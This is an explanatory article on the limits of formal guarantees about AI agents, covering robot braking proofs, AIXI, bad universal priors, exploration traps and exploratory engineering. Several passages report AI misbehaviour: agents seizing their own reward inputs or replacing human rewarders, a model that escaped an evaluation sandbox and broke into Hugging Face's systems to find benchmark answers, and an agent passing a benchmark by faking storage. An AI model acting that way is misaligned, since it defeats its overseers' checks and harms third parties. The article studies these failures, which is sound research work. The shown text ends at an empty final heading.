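# What formal proofs can and cannot guarantee about AI agents

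## What a proof about an agent states

A formal proof about an AI agent is a mathematical argument that an agent of a stated kind, acting in an environment of a stated kind, will behave in a stated way. Researchers have proved such results about idealised agents that no computer could run and about the control software of ordinary wheeled robots. The work draws on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward), logic, and formal verification, in which a machine checks a proof that a program, network or design meets its specification.

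### The interaction loop

An *agent* is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Its *environment* is whatever receives those actions and returns observations and rewards. The two take turns:

agent → action → environment → observation and reward → agent → and so on

For a warehouse robot, the action might be a brake or throttle setting, the observation a reading of speed and distance, and the reward one point for each parcel delivered. The *history* is the sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every possible history, including the many that never occur. Because the policy depends on the whole history, it already includes any learning. For example, a robot that drives more slowly after a skid is still following the same policy.

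The *value* of a policy is the total reward it is expected to collect in a given environment, often with later rewards discounted to keep the sum finite. Because value is an average, a policy with a high value can still be unsafe. Suppose a robot earns one point per parcel delivered and loses 50 points for a crash. A fast policy delivers ten parcels an hour with a 1% chance of a crash, so its value over the hour is 10 − 0.01 × 50 = 9.5. A slow policy delivers eight parcels and never crashes, so its value is 8. An agent that maximises value will therefore choose the fast policy. Designers who want no crashes at all have to write a separate *specification*, which is a formal statement of a property the system must have. Here it could be "in no possible history does the robot touch anything", which only the slow policy meets.

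### Assumptions and conclusion

Theorems about agents have the form "if these assumptions hold, then this property follows." The assumptions describe the agent, its environment and the starting state. A *guarantee* is the conclusion together with those assumptions, so the claim that a robot is "provably safe" is incomplete without them.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out a family of approaches to building AI with such guarantees. These approaches use three components: a mathematical model of how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification that defines what must hold, and a verifier that establishes that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The world model can be incomplete, and how much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where people will use the system. For example, a model for avoiding walls can omit their colour,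 but it almost always needs to include the floor's grip.

A robot driving straight at a wall at 10 m/s starts braking 15 m away, and its brakes slow it by at least 5 m/s². Each metre of braking takes at least 2 × 5 = 10 off the square of its speed. The square starts at 100, so it reaches zero within 10 m, which proves that the robot stops before the wall. In general, the robot stops within v²/(2a), where v is its speed when it starts braking and a is the weakest braking the brakes will deliver.

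On a wet floor, the same brakes deliver only 2.5 m/s². The robot now needs 20 m to stop but has only 15 m, so it hits the wall at 5 m/s. The crash doesn't invalidate the proof, because the theorem applies only if the brakes deliver at least 5 m/s².

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues proved theorems of this kind in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016), using KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix computer decisions with continuous motion. They wrote their safety theorems as F → [α]G, which means that if F is true at the start, G is true after every possible run of α. In their simplest case, α combines the robot's control decisions with its physical motion, F includes the condition that the robot starts at rest, and G is the condition that the robot is a positive distance from every stationary obstacle.

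Their safe distance is longer than v²/2a, because a real controller takes time to react. With b for the minimum braking, A for the maximum acceleration and ε for the longest delay between decisions, the robot may accelerate only if its clearance exceeds

v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

If the robot holds its speed during the delay, A is zero and the second term reduces to εv. A half-second delay at 10 m/s then adds 5 m, so the robot needs 15 m to stop instead of 10, and 15 m is all it has. The short proof above therefore had a second hidden assumption, that the robot reacts instantly. If that assumption is false, the robot could hit the wall even on a dry floor.

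Designers can include the wet floor in the theorem's assumptions. Mitsch and colleagues let the brakes lose strength by an unknown factor, up to a known bound, and designed the controller for the worst case. Ignoring the delay, a robot whose brakes keep at least half their strength needs up to 20 m to stop from 10 m/s, and with 15 m of clearance it has to stay below about 8.7 m/s. This guarantee covers the wet floor but not ice that leaves only a quarter of the braking. Covering the ice as well would lower the limit to about 6.1 m/s. The robot has to drive more slowly as the guarantee covers a greater loss of braking, and the guarantee still holds only up to the bound that the designers chose.

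### Four uses of proof

People prove theorems about agents for four purposes. One is to predict what a whole class of agents will do. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied agents modelled on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's formula for an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, and showed that some agents of this type would maximise their reward by taking direct control of their own inputs. Nobody had built such an agent or wanted that behaviour, but the theorem applies to any agent that fits the definition. Orseau discussed the result with Luke Muehlhauser in a 2013 interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*.

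A designer works in the opposite direction, starting from a property and looking for an agent that has it. The robot proofs take this approach. Mitsch and colleagues derived the distance condition by working out which choices always leave the robot able to stop. A route planner can then use any method, provided that something checks its choices against the condition before the robot acts on them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists a more ambitious version, in which researchers would turn part of what a trained system has learned into formally verified code. It compares the system to a human physicist, who could typically program a rocket-steering algorithm she had discovered, but could not write down the image processing by which she recognises her mother. Similarly, researchers may never be able to turn some of a system's abilities into code that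 anyone could verify.

Verification in the narrower sense starts from an existing system. Programmers can code a sound design badly, so a proof about the design does not show that the code is correct. Before Mitsch and colleagues formally verified the robot's motion, another group had used the proof assistant Isabelle to verify that a C program correctly implements the same obstacle-avoidance method, the dynamic window algorithm. That group reasoned about the motion only with pen and paper, and Mitsch and colleagues did not verify the code. A safety case for an actual robot needs formal proofs about both the motion and the code.

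Proofs can also show that something is impossible. On the wet floor, at 10 m/s with 15 m left and no room to steer, no controller can keep the robot from hitting the wall. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that verification also has a limit. For any sound proof system whose theorems a computer could list, some individual cases contain too much information for the system to handle, however fast the computer. Impossibility results depend on their assumptions as much as other results do, so the one about the robot no longer applies if the robot has room to steer.

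### Why anyone wants a proof

Testing has an advantage over proof because it can run the real robot on the real floor, but it covers only the cases that somebody tried. Mitsch and colleagues write that testing and simulation can find bugs but cannot show that there are none. A field test might run one version of the software at a top speed of 2 m/s, whereas their theorems represent the top speed as a symbol and hold for every value of it.

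An agent meant to run for years will meet most of its untried cases in the future, which concerned Orseau. Muehlhauser had asked him about other routes to general AI, including cognitive architectures such as SOAR, which are designs for a whole mind built from parts. Orseau thought it very difficult to tell whether such a design would work correctly on its own over several decades. He preferred simple, general designs with a proof of convergence or some other important property, because these can give confidence that a design will work "for more than a few days ahead".

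A convergence proof shows that some quantity approaches a limit as the history grows, for instance that the gap between what an agent predicts and what happens shrinks to zero. It therefore covers behaviour long after deployment, which testers cannot wait to observe. On its own, it does not establish how long convergence takes, so the errors could last a century before dying out. It also holds only under its assumptions. In 2011, for example, Orseau proved convergence for an agent that seeks knowledge instead of reward, but only in environments without any element of chance. Where chance is involved, such an agent may mistake noise for information, and Orseau pictured it staring forever at a detuned television. By the time of the interview, he, Tor Lattimore and Hutter were finishing a version that allowed for chance.

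The AI agents now in use have given people more practical reasons for formal verification. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It argues that humans may be unable to monitor fully what AI agents do, that the agents might exploit weaknesses in the systems they run on, and that a proof can remove a whole class of weaknesses, while a patch removes one. High costs used to limit verification, because few engineers could use the tools and verified software took enormous labour. The agenda says that AI coding agents could lower these costs, but that verification cannot eliminate every risk.

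Researchers can also prove theorems about an agent before anyone has built it, because a proof requires only a definition of the agent, not a working system to test. Some argue that people should work out how to control very capable agents before those agents exist, and they call the study of designs beyond present technology exploratory engineering. How useful this work is depends on whether the agents people eventually build resemble the ones in the definitions.

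### Where a guarantee can part from reality

First, the agent that runs may differ from the one the theorem describes, either because of a coding error or because nobody has a usable description of the agent. The lack of a description is a particular problem for trained systems, whose behaviour comes from fitting a neural network to data or reward. *AutoAssumption* (2026), a paper on using a language model and the proof checker Lean to find algorithms for machine-learning systems, illustrates the problem. A proof can establish that one memory-management algorithm uses less memory than another, but the quality of a language model's answers depends on statistics of the data that researchers do not fully understand, so the paper uses benchmarks to assess it.

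Orseau pointed out a more basic mismatch between the interaction loop and real agents. The loop puts the agent's decision-making outside the environment, but any real agent is a program that the world computes and can alter. An agent in the loop can still predict that a falling anvil will destroy its sensors and limbs, since those can count as part of the environment. But the loop cannot represent an anvil or an intruder changing how the agent computes.

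The braking proof failed in its assumptions about the environment. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) call the difference between the modelled world and the real one the model gap. They argue that nobody can certify that this gap is closed in an open, changing world, because a fuller description of the world is only another model, which might not match the world either. In one of their cases, from July 2026, evaluators at OpenAI assumed that the test environment for a cybersecurity benchmark was isolated. The AI model being tested exploited an unknown flaw in the software that supplied its packages, reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the benchmark's answers. A theorem that assumed this isolation would have remained true, but it would not have prevented the break-in.

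Mitsch and colleagues address the model gap with a monitor that compares sensor readings with the model while the robot runs and stops the robot when they differ. This helps when the mismatch appears early. If the robot first brakes on the wet floor 15 m from the wall, the monitor detects the mismatch only after braking has begun.

The specification may also not capture what people wanted, a problem Krentsel and colleagues call the requirement gap. In their running example, an AI agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves data and returns it on request. Throughput rose about sixfold and the program passed every correctness test, but it did this by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values on demand instead of storing them. Nobody had specified that a store must keep what its users put in. A proof in place of the tests would have confirmed only that the program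 met these incomplete requirements. *AutoAssumption* notes the same limitation in Lean, which checks a proof against the formal statement but leaves a person to judge whether that statement matches what the field means.

A robot that never moves satisfies "never collide", so Mitsch and colleagues also proved that their robot could reach a goal. A common definition of robot safety, called passive safety, counts a robot as safe if it is standing still when a collision happens. This allows the robot to stop suddenly in front of something that cannot brake in time. The same team then proved a stricter property, which requires the robot to leave moving obstacles enough room to stop.

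For a small enough task, the specification and the model can both be exact. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers under fixed Boolean logic. There are 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and the right answer for each is (x + y) mod 256. But this covers only whether the sum is correct. Covering the adder's speed, or its behavior when it overheats, requires extending the specification and the model, and either extension can leave something out.

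## Specifying an ideal agent: AIXI

The robot proofs start from a model of brakes, floors and obstacles that engineers wrote for one kind of machine. An agent that has to cope with any environment has no such model, so AIXI starts from every model that a computer could run. It gives simpler models more weight, discards those that its experience contradicts, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward under the rest. AIXI combines decision theory, which finds the best policy when the environment's probabilities are known, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction from the 1960s, which predicts data when they are unknown. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, replaced the unknown probabilities in the formula from decision theory with Solomonoff's.

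### Programs as hypotheses

In AIXI, a hypothesis about the environment is a program that reads the agent's actions one at a time and prints an observation and a reward after each. For example, a program for a light switch would print "light on" after every odd-numbered press.

Hutter fixes one reference machine, a *universal Turing machine*, which is an idealised computer that can run any program. A program of ℓ bits has the weight 2^(−ℓ), which is the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for every bit. No complete program on this machine is the beginning of a longer one, so the weights add up to at most 1. They define the *universal prior*, which gives every computable hypothesis a starting probability and favours those with short programs. The length of the shortest program for something is its *Kolmogorov complexity*, K. An environment with a K of 20 bits therefore starts with a weight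 of at least 2^(−20), or about one in a million.

The agent updates these weights by Bayes' rule, which is simple here because each program gives exactly one response to each sequence of actions. The agent discards every program whose output doesn't match the history, then divides the remaining weights by their sum so that they add up to 1. The same method covers environments that involve chance, because a mixture of deterministic programs can reproduce any computable probabilities.

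Updating can lead to the truth only if the true environment is among the hypotheses, an assumption called *realisability*. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) calls it a grain of truth. Where it holds, Bayesian predictions converge on the true probabilities, even if the environment keeps changing or never returns to an earlier state. For AIXI, realisability requires only that the environment be computable. This is a mild condition by the standards of the field, but it excludes environments that contain AIXI, because no computer can run AIXI. The theory also places AIXI outside its environment.

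### The formula

AIXI plans up to a fixed last step, the *horizon*, and its calculation is easiest to follow backwards. At the last step, the agent averages each action's reward over the surviving programs and takes the action with the highest average. One step earlier, it considers each action, every possible response, and the choice it would then make at the last step. Repeated back to the present, the calculation alternates between a maximum over the agent's actions and an expectation over the environment's responses.

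The whole agent fits on one line, as in the Alignment Forum post *intuitive explanation of aixi*. With a for an action, r for a reward, and x for an observation and its reward together, the action at step k is

aₖ = argmax_aₖ Σ_xₖ max_aₖ₊₁ Σ_xₖ₊₁ … max_aₘ Σ_xₘ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where the last sum covers every program q that responds to the actions a₁…aₘ with exactly x₁…xₘ.

Read from left to right, the formula selects the action aₖ that maximizes everything to its right. It sums over every observation and reward xₖ that could follow. For each of them, it takes the maximum over the next action aₖ₊₁, sums over the possible responses to that action, and continues this way to the horizon m. Each path through this tree of possibilities contributes the reward in the brackets, from the present step to the last, multiplied by the total weight of the programs that would produce that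 path.

The updating happens inside the last sum, where a program that would have produced a different past contributes nothing because x₁…xₘ includes everything that has already happened. The formula doesn't divide the weights to turn them into probabilities, since dividing every option's value by the same number wouldn't change which is largest.

A designer still has to choose two things, the horizon and the reference machine. In 2003, Hutter thought that the horizon was the only significant arbitrary choice and that AIXI depended only slightly on the machine. A small example shows how much can depend on either choice.

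### A worked example

Suppose an agent has two actions, left and right, and considers just three environments. Going left gives a reward of 0.5 in all of them, and they differ in what happens after the agent goes right.

| Environment | Program length | Raw weight | Normalised weight | Going right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 4/7 | pays 0 |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 2/7 | pays 1 |
| C | 4 bits | 1/16 | 1/7 | pays 0 and ends all later reward |

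An agent that always goes left collects 0.5m over m steps. It learns nothing, because all three environments predict the same 0.5, so their weights don't change.

An agent that tries right first will find out whether it is in B. If it receives 1, it keeps going right and collects m in total. If it receives 0, it is in A or C, now with probabilities 4/5 and 1/5, and its best choice in either case is to go left from then on. That earns 0.5(m − 1) in A and nothing in C. The expected total is

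(4/7) × 0.5(m − 1) + (2/7) × m + (1/7) × 0 = (4/7)m − 2/7.

This exceeds 0.5m only if m is greater than 4. With four steps the two plans tie, and with ten steps trying right is worth about 5.43, compared with 5 for the other plan. An agent that explores at all should do so immediately, because the benefit of finding B grows with the number of steps left.

Now suppose the designer picks a different reference machine, on which the program for C takes 3 bits instead of 4. The normalised weights become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Trying right is then worth

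(1/2) × 0.5(m − 1) + (1/4) × m = 0.5m − 0.25,

which is less than 0.5m however long the horizon. The agent never explores, and if it is in fact in B, it forgoes half the reward it could have had. More experience doesn't help, because going left never changes the weights. A single bit in the encoding of an environment that the agent isn't even in has fixed its behaviour for good.

### What the prediction bound covers

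The strongest theorem behind AIXI concerns prediction without action. Suppose that some computable process μ generates a sequence of bits, and that the predictor's guesses have no effect on the sequence. At step t, let μₜ be the true probability that the next bit is 0 and ξₜ the probability that Solomonoff's method gives it. Solomonoff proved that, up to an additive constant,

Σₜ E[(ξₜ − μₜ)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ),

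where E is the expectation over sequences from μ and the sum runs over all time. If μ has a complexity of 100 bits, the right-hand side is about 35. A prediction that is off by 0.1 uses up 0.01 of this, so apart from the constant the predictor can expect at most about 3,500 errors of that size, ever. Since the sum is finite, the errors must shrink to zero.

Hutter extended this to a predictor that suffers a loss between 0 and 1 on each guess. If a predictor that knew μ would lose L in total, the universal predictor is expected to lose at most 2 ln 2 · K(μ) + 2√(L ln 2 · K(μ)) more. If K(μ) is 100 bits and L is one million, the expected extra loss is below 17,000, or 1.7% of L.

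The choice of reference machine matters little to these results in the long run. Changing the machine multiplies the probability of any sequence by a factor that stays between two fixed constants, and *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains that theorists in this area usually treat the choice as insignificant for this reason. But the constants can matter a great deal in the short run. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes the error bounds as finite but arbitrarily large on any particular sequence. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than m bits, the bound allows the predictor to get all of the first m bits wrong.

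In the worked example, changing the machine raised the weight of C from 1/7 to 1/4 and lowered each of the other two by an eighth of its value. No weight changed by a factor of two, and the change would hardly affect a predictor. It permanently changed the agent's behaviour, because an agent's choices decide which data it gets. AIXI inherits only *on-policy* convergence, meaning that it comes to predict the results of what it actually does. The agent that always goes left expects and receives 0.5 per step, so its predictions are perfect even though it has no evidence about going right.

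Hutter gave two examples to show that prediction bounds do not carry over to action. In the first, the agent's first action leads to either maximum reward forever or none, and the correct action differs between two versions of the environment. Any policy that does well in one version therefore fails completely in the other. The second example works like a combination lock, where only one of a great many actions earns a reward. If the code is 20 bits long, an observer who repeatedly watches someone else open the lock has about 20 bits to learn, but an agent that has to find the code itself may need about a million tries. In general, for an environment of complexity K, the number of errors can grow like 2^K instead of K, so the guarantee is useless for complex environments within any realistic lifetime.

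### Optimality on average, and Pareto optimality

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent achieves a higher expected total reward, averaged over all computable environments and weighted by the universal prior. Another agent may do better in any single environment.

Over ten steps, for example, an agent that tries right first collects a reward of 4.5 in A, 10 in B and 0 in C, while one that stays left collects 5 in each. The expected reward for trying right first is 5.43 under the original weights and 4.75 under the revised ones, compared with 5 for staying left under either. The AIXI formula therefore prescribes trying right first on one machine and staying left on the other, and each policy is optimal under its own prior.

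AIXI is optimal in this sense almost by definition, because it is defined as the policy that maximises this average. The proof has to show that a maximum exists. Leike and Hutter's version assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the agent has finitely many actions and possible observations, and that the discounts on future rewards add up to a finite number. Hutter suggested that AIXI could be regarded as optimal by construction, just as statisticians accept a Bayesian solution once they have accepted its prior, which would make the theorem only as persuasive as the prior.

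The definition of Pareto optimality doesn't involve a prior, so it seems to avoid the problem. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In the example, exploring and staying left both qualify, since each beats the other in some environment. Always going right doesn't, because it collects 0 in A, 10 in B and 0 in C, while the agent that tries right once does better in A and equally well in B and C.

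Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter then proved that every policy is, even one that does nothing, as long as the set of environments includes all the computable ones. To see why, add an environment D, in which the first move to the right gives no reward, a second gives 1 and secures a reward of 1 at every later step, and going left on the second move ends all reward. Over ten steps in D, always going right collects 9, while a rival policy that tries right once and then turns left collects nothing, so the rival no longer dominates always going right. A rival that turns left only after two unrewarded moves to the right still dominates, but it fails in a version of D where the reward starts one step later. Further versions rule out rivals that turn left later still, and the set of all computable environments contains every such version. For any policy and any rival that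 threatens to dominate it, there is a computable environment like D that rewards the policy and gives the rival nothing from the first point where they differ.

### Bad universal priors

The one-bit change in the example made an agent too timid. Leike and Hutter showed that a bad choice of machine can make AIXI do almost anything.

Their main construction is the *dogmatic prior*. It starts with any computable policy, such as always going left, and an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture of environments as long as the agent follows that policy. After the agent's first departure from the policy, the environment gives a reward of 0 forever. The new prior puts almost all its weight on this environment and leaves a small share, set by ε, for the ordinary mixture. Every computable environment still has a positive weight, so the prior counts as universal.

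The agent can't learn that the threat is empty, because the two parts of the prior make identical predictions until it disobeys. With rewards scaled so that the best possible value is 1, disobeying is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), slightly less than ε. So if the agent expects more than ε from the prescribed policy under the ordinary mixture, following it is the only optimal action. If ε is 0.01, the agent departs from the policy only once the value it expects from following it has fallen to about 1% of the maximum. Environment C had the same effect on a smaller scale.

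Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can hold AIXI to a policy that gets only every third bit right, for an average reward of 1/3, while random guessing would average 1/2. Solomonoff's bound still applies to AIXI's predictions of what it will observe, but AIXI doesn't act on better guesses because the prior makes departing from the policy look too risky.

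A second construction, the *indifference prior*, applies to agents with a fixed lifetime of m steps. If the agent has two actions, the reference machine reads the first m bits of each program as a mask, and switches the agent's action to the other one at each step where the mask has a 1. All masks are equally likely, so on average the agent's actions make no difference to what follows. Every policy is then optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

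These theorems establish that bad universal priors exist. Requiring a natural machine might exclude them, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of one. Leike and Hutter considered requiring that the chosen machine and some standard machine can each imitate the other with a short program. But a dogmatic machine with ε at 0.01 needs only about 7 extra bits to imitate the standard one, and the standard machine can also imitate the dogmatic one with a short program if the prescribed policy is simple, such as doing nothing. The requirement also leaves open which machine should be the standard. An earlier attempt by Markus Müller ranked machines by how easily they simulate one another, but it failed because the probabilities it needed do not exist. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* adds the partial condition that a natural class of machines would have to exclude some of the arbitrary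 reweightings on which the bad priors rely.

Some guarantees still hold for more limited agents or environments. An agent that looks only one step ahead succeeds at sequence prediction, since no threat of later punishment can affect it. A Bayesian agent approaches optimal behaviour if it considers only *ergodic* Markov decision processes, in which it can reach any state from any other, and looks further ahead as time passes. But for the class of all computable environments, Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no optimality result that is both nontrivial and independent of the reference machine. They call AIXI a relative theory of intelligence. The Legg–Hutter intelligence measure, which averages performance in the same way, is also relative to the reference machine.

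### Exploration and traps

Leike and Hutter attributed the problem to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts the future has to start collecting reward before it knows much, so it relies on its prior and never gathers the evidence that would correct that prior. The obvious remedy is to make the agent explore more.

That remedy is meant to achieve *asymptotic optimality*. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between its value and the best value still attainable shrinks to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap, averaged over time, shrinks to zero. Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI has neither property, and the agent that always goes left in B illustrates why.

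*Thompson sampling* does better. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. In the worked example, it draws B with probability 2/7 each time, so it has a 97% chance of trying right within ten draws. On the second machine the chance is 94%, so the encoding that stopped AIXI from ever exploring makes little difference here. Leike (2016) proved in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in this average sense, assuming the true environment belongs to a known countable class.

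Researchers first thought strong asymptotic optimality was impossible, and Leike and Hutter's 2015 survey of optimality notions lists it as such. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) later presented an agent called Inq that achieves it in all computable environments. Inq explores more often when it expects to learn more. The proof requires a bounded horizon, so the agent never looks more than a fixed distance ahead. It remained open whether a more farsighted agent could have the property.

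In environment C, Thompson sampling explores by moving right just as readily as it does in B, and so loses all future reward. It still counts as asymptotically optimal, because the definition compares the agent with the best policy from its current position, and after a move to the right in C every policy earns nothing. Leike and Hutter had warned that an agent could meet the weak criterion by entering traps.

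*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a general theorem showing that the danger is not limited to C. The theorem assumes that the true environment is computable and that it offers no way to approach maximum reward forever, which they call the No Heaven assumption. If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then for any event, such as the agent's destruction, with probability 1 the event either happens or becomes inaccessible. Inaccessible means that the agent eventually has no recognisable opportunity to cause the event with even a small fixed probability. They describe an agent that can no longer destroy itself as incapacitated, because for a capable agent in the real world this would mean an enormous loss of ability. They also proved a slightly weaker version for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, in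 which such opportunities may continue but the share of time they occupy tends to zero.

The proof shows that these agents must keep retrying every course of action that a program can describe, in any situation that keeps recurring. Suppose an agent has turned right 100 times without benefit and gives up. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen, but the 101st right turn there leads to maximum reward forever. The agent would miss that reward, so it wouldn't be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. The same argument applies after any number of attempts. If each attempt carries a 1% risk of destruction, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 attempts, and it won't stop at 500. Thompson sampling and Inq explore in this way even where the No Heaven assumption fails.

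Most work on reinforcement learning assumes that every mistake is recoverable. Under a recoverability assumption, Leike proved that Thompson sampling has *sublinear regret*, which means that the average reward it loses per step, compared with following the best policy from the start, approaches zero. Cohen and colleagues object that an algorithm designed for recoverable environments may fail catastrophically in a dangerous one, because the assumption rules out catastrophe. They propose leaving exploration to a trusted mentor, which guarantees only that the agent will eventually do at least as well as the mentor.

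Their result also makes AIXI's reluctance to explore look more reasonable. In one of their examples, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 afterwards, with an even chance that the date never comes. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action at the first step has an average value of at least 0.5875 per step, against 0.5 for ignoring it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the date will never come rises to at least 102/103, and another try is worth at most about 0.455. A Bayesian agent therefore stops trying. It may miss a reward that begins at step 150, but it avoids further risks for a reward it has good reason to think isn't there. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable. The dogmatic prior shows the harm of not exploring when the agent's reasons come from the encoding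 instead of from experience.

### Unbounded utility

All of these results assume bounded rewards. Without this assumption, the agent may have no expected values to compare.

Suppose an agent has a *utility function*, which assigns a number to its entire sequence of perceptions, instead of receiving a reward at each step. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) proves a theorem about such agents under three main assumptions. First, the agent gives a positive probability to every computable environment, and a program can calculate a lower bound on each probability from the environment's own program. Second, utility depends only on what the agent perceives. Third, utility is *computably unbounded*, which means that for any number, a program can find a beginning of a perception sequence that guarantees at least that much utility. If utility is unbounded above in this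 sense, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If it is also unbounded below, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

This happens because short programs can describe enormous numbers. The expression 10^(10^10) takes a few characters, but the number it describes has about ten billion digits. For each large number N, consider an environment that agrees with everything the agent has seen so far, so that observation can't rule it out, and then delivers perceptions with a utility of at least N. Its program needs little more than a description of N. As programs get longer, their weights shrink at a computable rate, while the largest number that programs of that length can describe grows faster than any computable function. Infinitely many of these environments therefore each add at least 1 to the expected utility, so the sum has no finite value.

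The result applies when the same kind of agent is given a more open-ended goal, such as a utility equal to the number of paperclips it will ever see. It doesn't apply to AIXI in its usual form, where rewards have a maximum and the agent either ignores rewards past a horizon or discounts later ones. De Blanc thought a bounded utility function was probably the simplest way to avoid the problem. He also suggested considering fewer environments, using a utility function that no program can compute, or letting utility depend on something other than perceptions, in which case his theorem would no longer apply but expected utility might still fail to exist.

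A best policy may not exist even when the utility function is bounded. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step n gives a utility of 1 − 1/n, while never pressing it gives 0. Utility never exceeds 1, but no policy is best because the agent can always do better by planning to press one step later. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which extends AIXI to general utility functions, excludes such cases by requiring utility to be continuous. Roughly, two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly equal utilities. The button example violates this condition because pressing at step one million and never pressing produce the same history for the first 999,999 steps, but their utilities differ by almost 1.

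## What an agent that cannot be built can teach

Nobody can run AIXI, and Leike and Hutter showed that its optimality depends on the choice of reference machine. Researchers still study it, some to learn which problems remain when computing power is no obstacle, and others to learn which hazards follow from an agent's definition. Ideal agents may also show how capable any agent could become, and their definitions are exact enough to argue about.

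### Problems that more computing power cannot solve

In an 1836 essay, Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that a person was hiding inside the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He also argued that no machine could ever play chess. He reasoned that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the last, but in chess no move has to follow from any other, and the opponent may do anything.

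Claude Shannon showed in 1950 how a computer could play chess perfectly. His program follows every legal line of play to its end, marks each final position as a win, draw or loss, and works backwards. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. It doesn't matter what the opponent plays, because the program finds an answer to every reply. The search always ends, because no game lasts more than 6,350 moves. A game can contain at most 96 pawn moves and 30 captures, and fifty moves without either make it a draw.

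No real computer could finish this search, and 47 years passed before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Programmers first had to find ways to search less, such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips a line of play once it is clear that one of the players would avoid it. But pruning improves a search through a tree of moves, an idea Poe did not have.

Shannon's method is an *unbounded solution*, a program that would solve the problem on a large enough computer. Any program that works on an ordinary computer would also work on a larger one. So if people can't describe a solution even with unlimited computing power, faster hardware wouldn't help them write one.

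The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used this test to choose research problems. In a 2015 post about its approach, it imagined a computer the size of Jupiter with the goal of making as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

AIXI's method works for a different kind of task. Suppose an indestructible box displays pictures and questions about them, then scores the answers. A scaled-down AIXI could learn to score well, because it only needs to know what score each hypothesis predicts. (If the box were breakable, the best plan might be to open it and change the score.) The diamond maker has to look inside its hypotheses and count carbon atoms, but each hypothesis is an arbitrary program with no part labelled "carbon". Even if a programmer found and labelled the right part, the label would have to still apply after the agent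 discovered that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. MIRI concluded that nobody knew how to do this even by brute force.

This gap in understanding would not necessarily stop someone from building a diamond maker before anyone can explain how it represents diamonds. Evolution produced human brains without a theory of intelligence, and engineers train neural networks without fully knowing why the training works.

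MIRI worried that such a system would be dangerous. Its post describes a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillating circuit. One design used the board's circuit tracks as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, without using the board's capacitors. Tests on a simulated board would not have revealed this unless the programmers had thought to simulate radio.

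### Hazards that follow from a definition

In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that the known laws of physics allowed someone to write all 24 volumes of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin. Nobody could do it then, but in 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an area smaller than a pinhead. Eric Drexler called this kind of study exploratory engineering. *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) applied it to AI by proposing to derive hazards from the mathematical form of a whole class of agents before anyone has built one, whereas formal verification and testing need a particular system to examine.

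They excluded AIXI itself, because exploratory engineering concerns things that could exist. Instead they considered variants that a computer could in principle run, which assume the environment contains a finite amount of information. One of their examples is Daniel Dewey's result that such agents will generally find and modify whatever produces their rewards, so an agent rewarded by people would try to replace those people with something more reliable.

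As a precedent, Muehlhauser and Hibbard cite the *confinement problem*, which is how to stop a program from leaking the data it handles. Butler Lampson identified it from theoretical models in 1973, and security researchers then worked on it. The comparison with Feynman is looser, because every device has to obey the laws of physics but an AI system doesn't have to maximise expected reward. The derived hazards therefore apply only to systems that come close to maximising it. Muehlhauser and Hibbard acknowledge that they stretch Drexler's definition and that AIXI-like models might never lead to useful designs.

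### Which failures carry over to weaker agents

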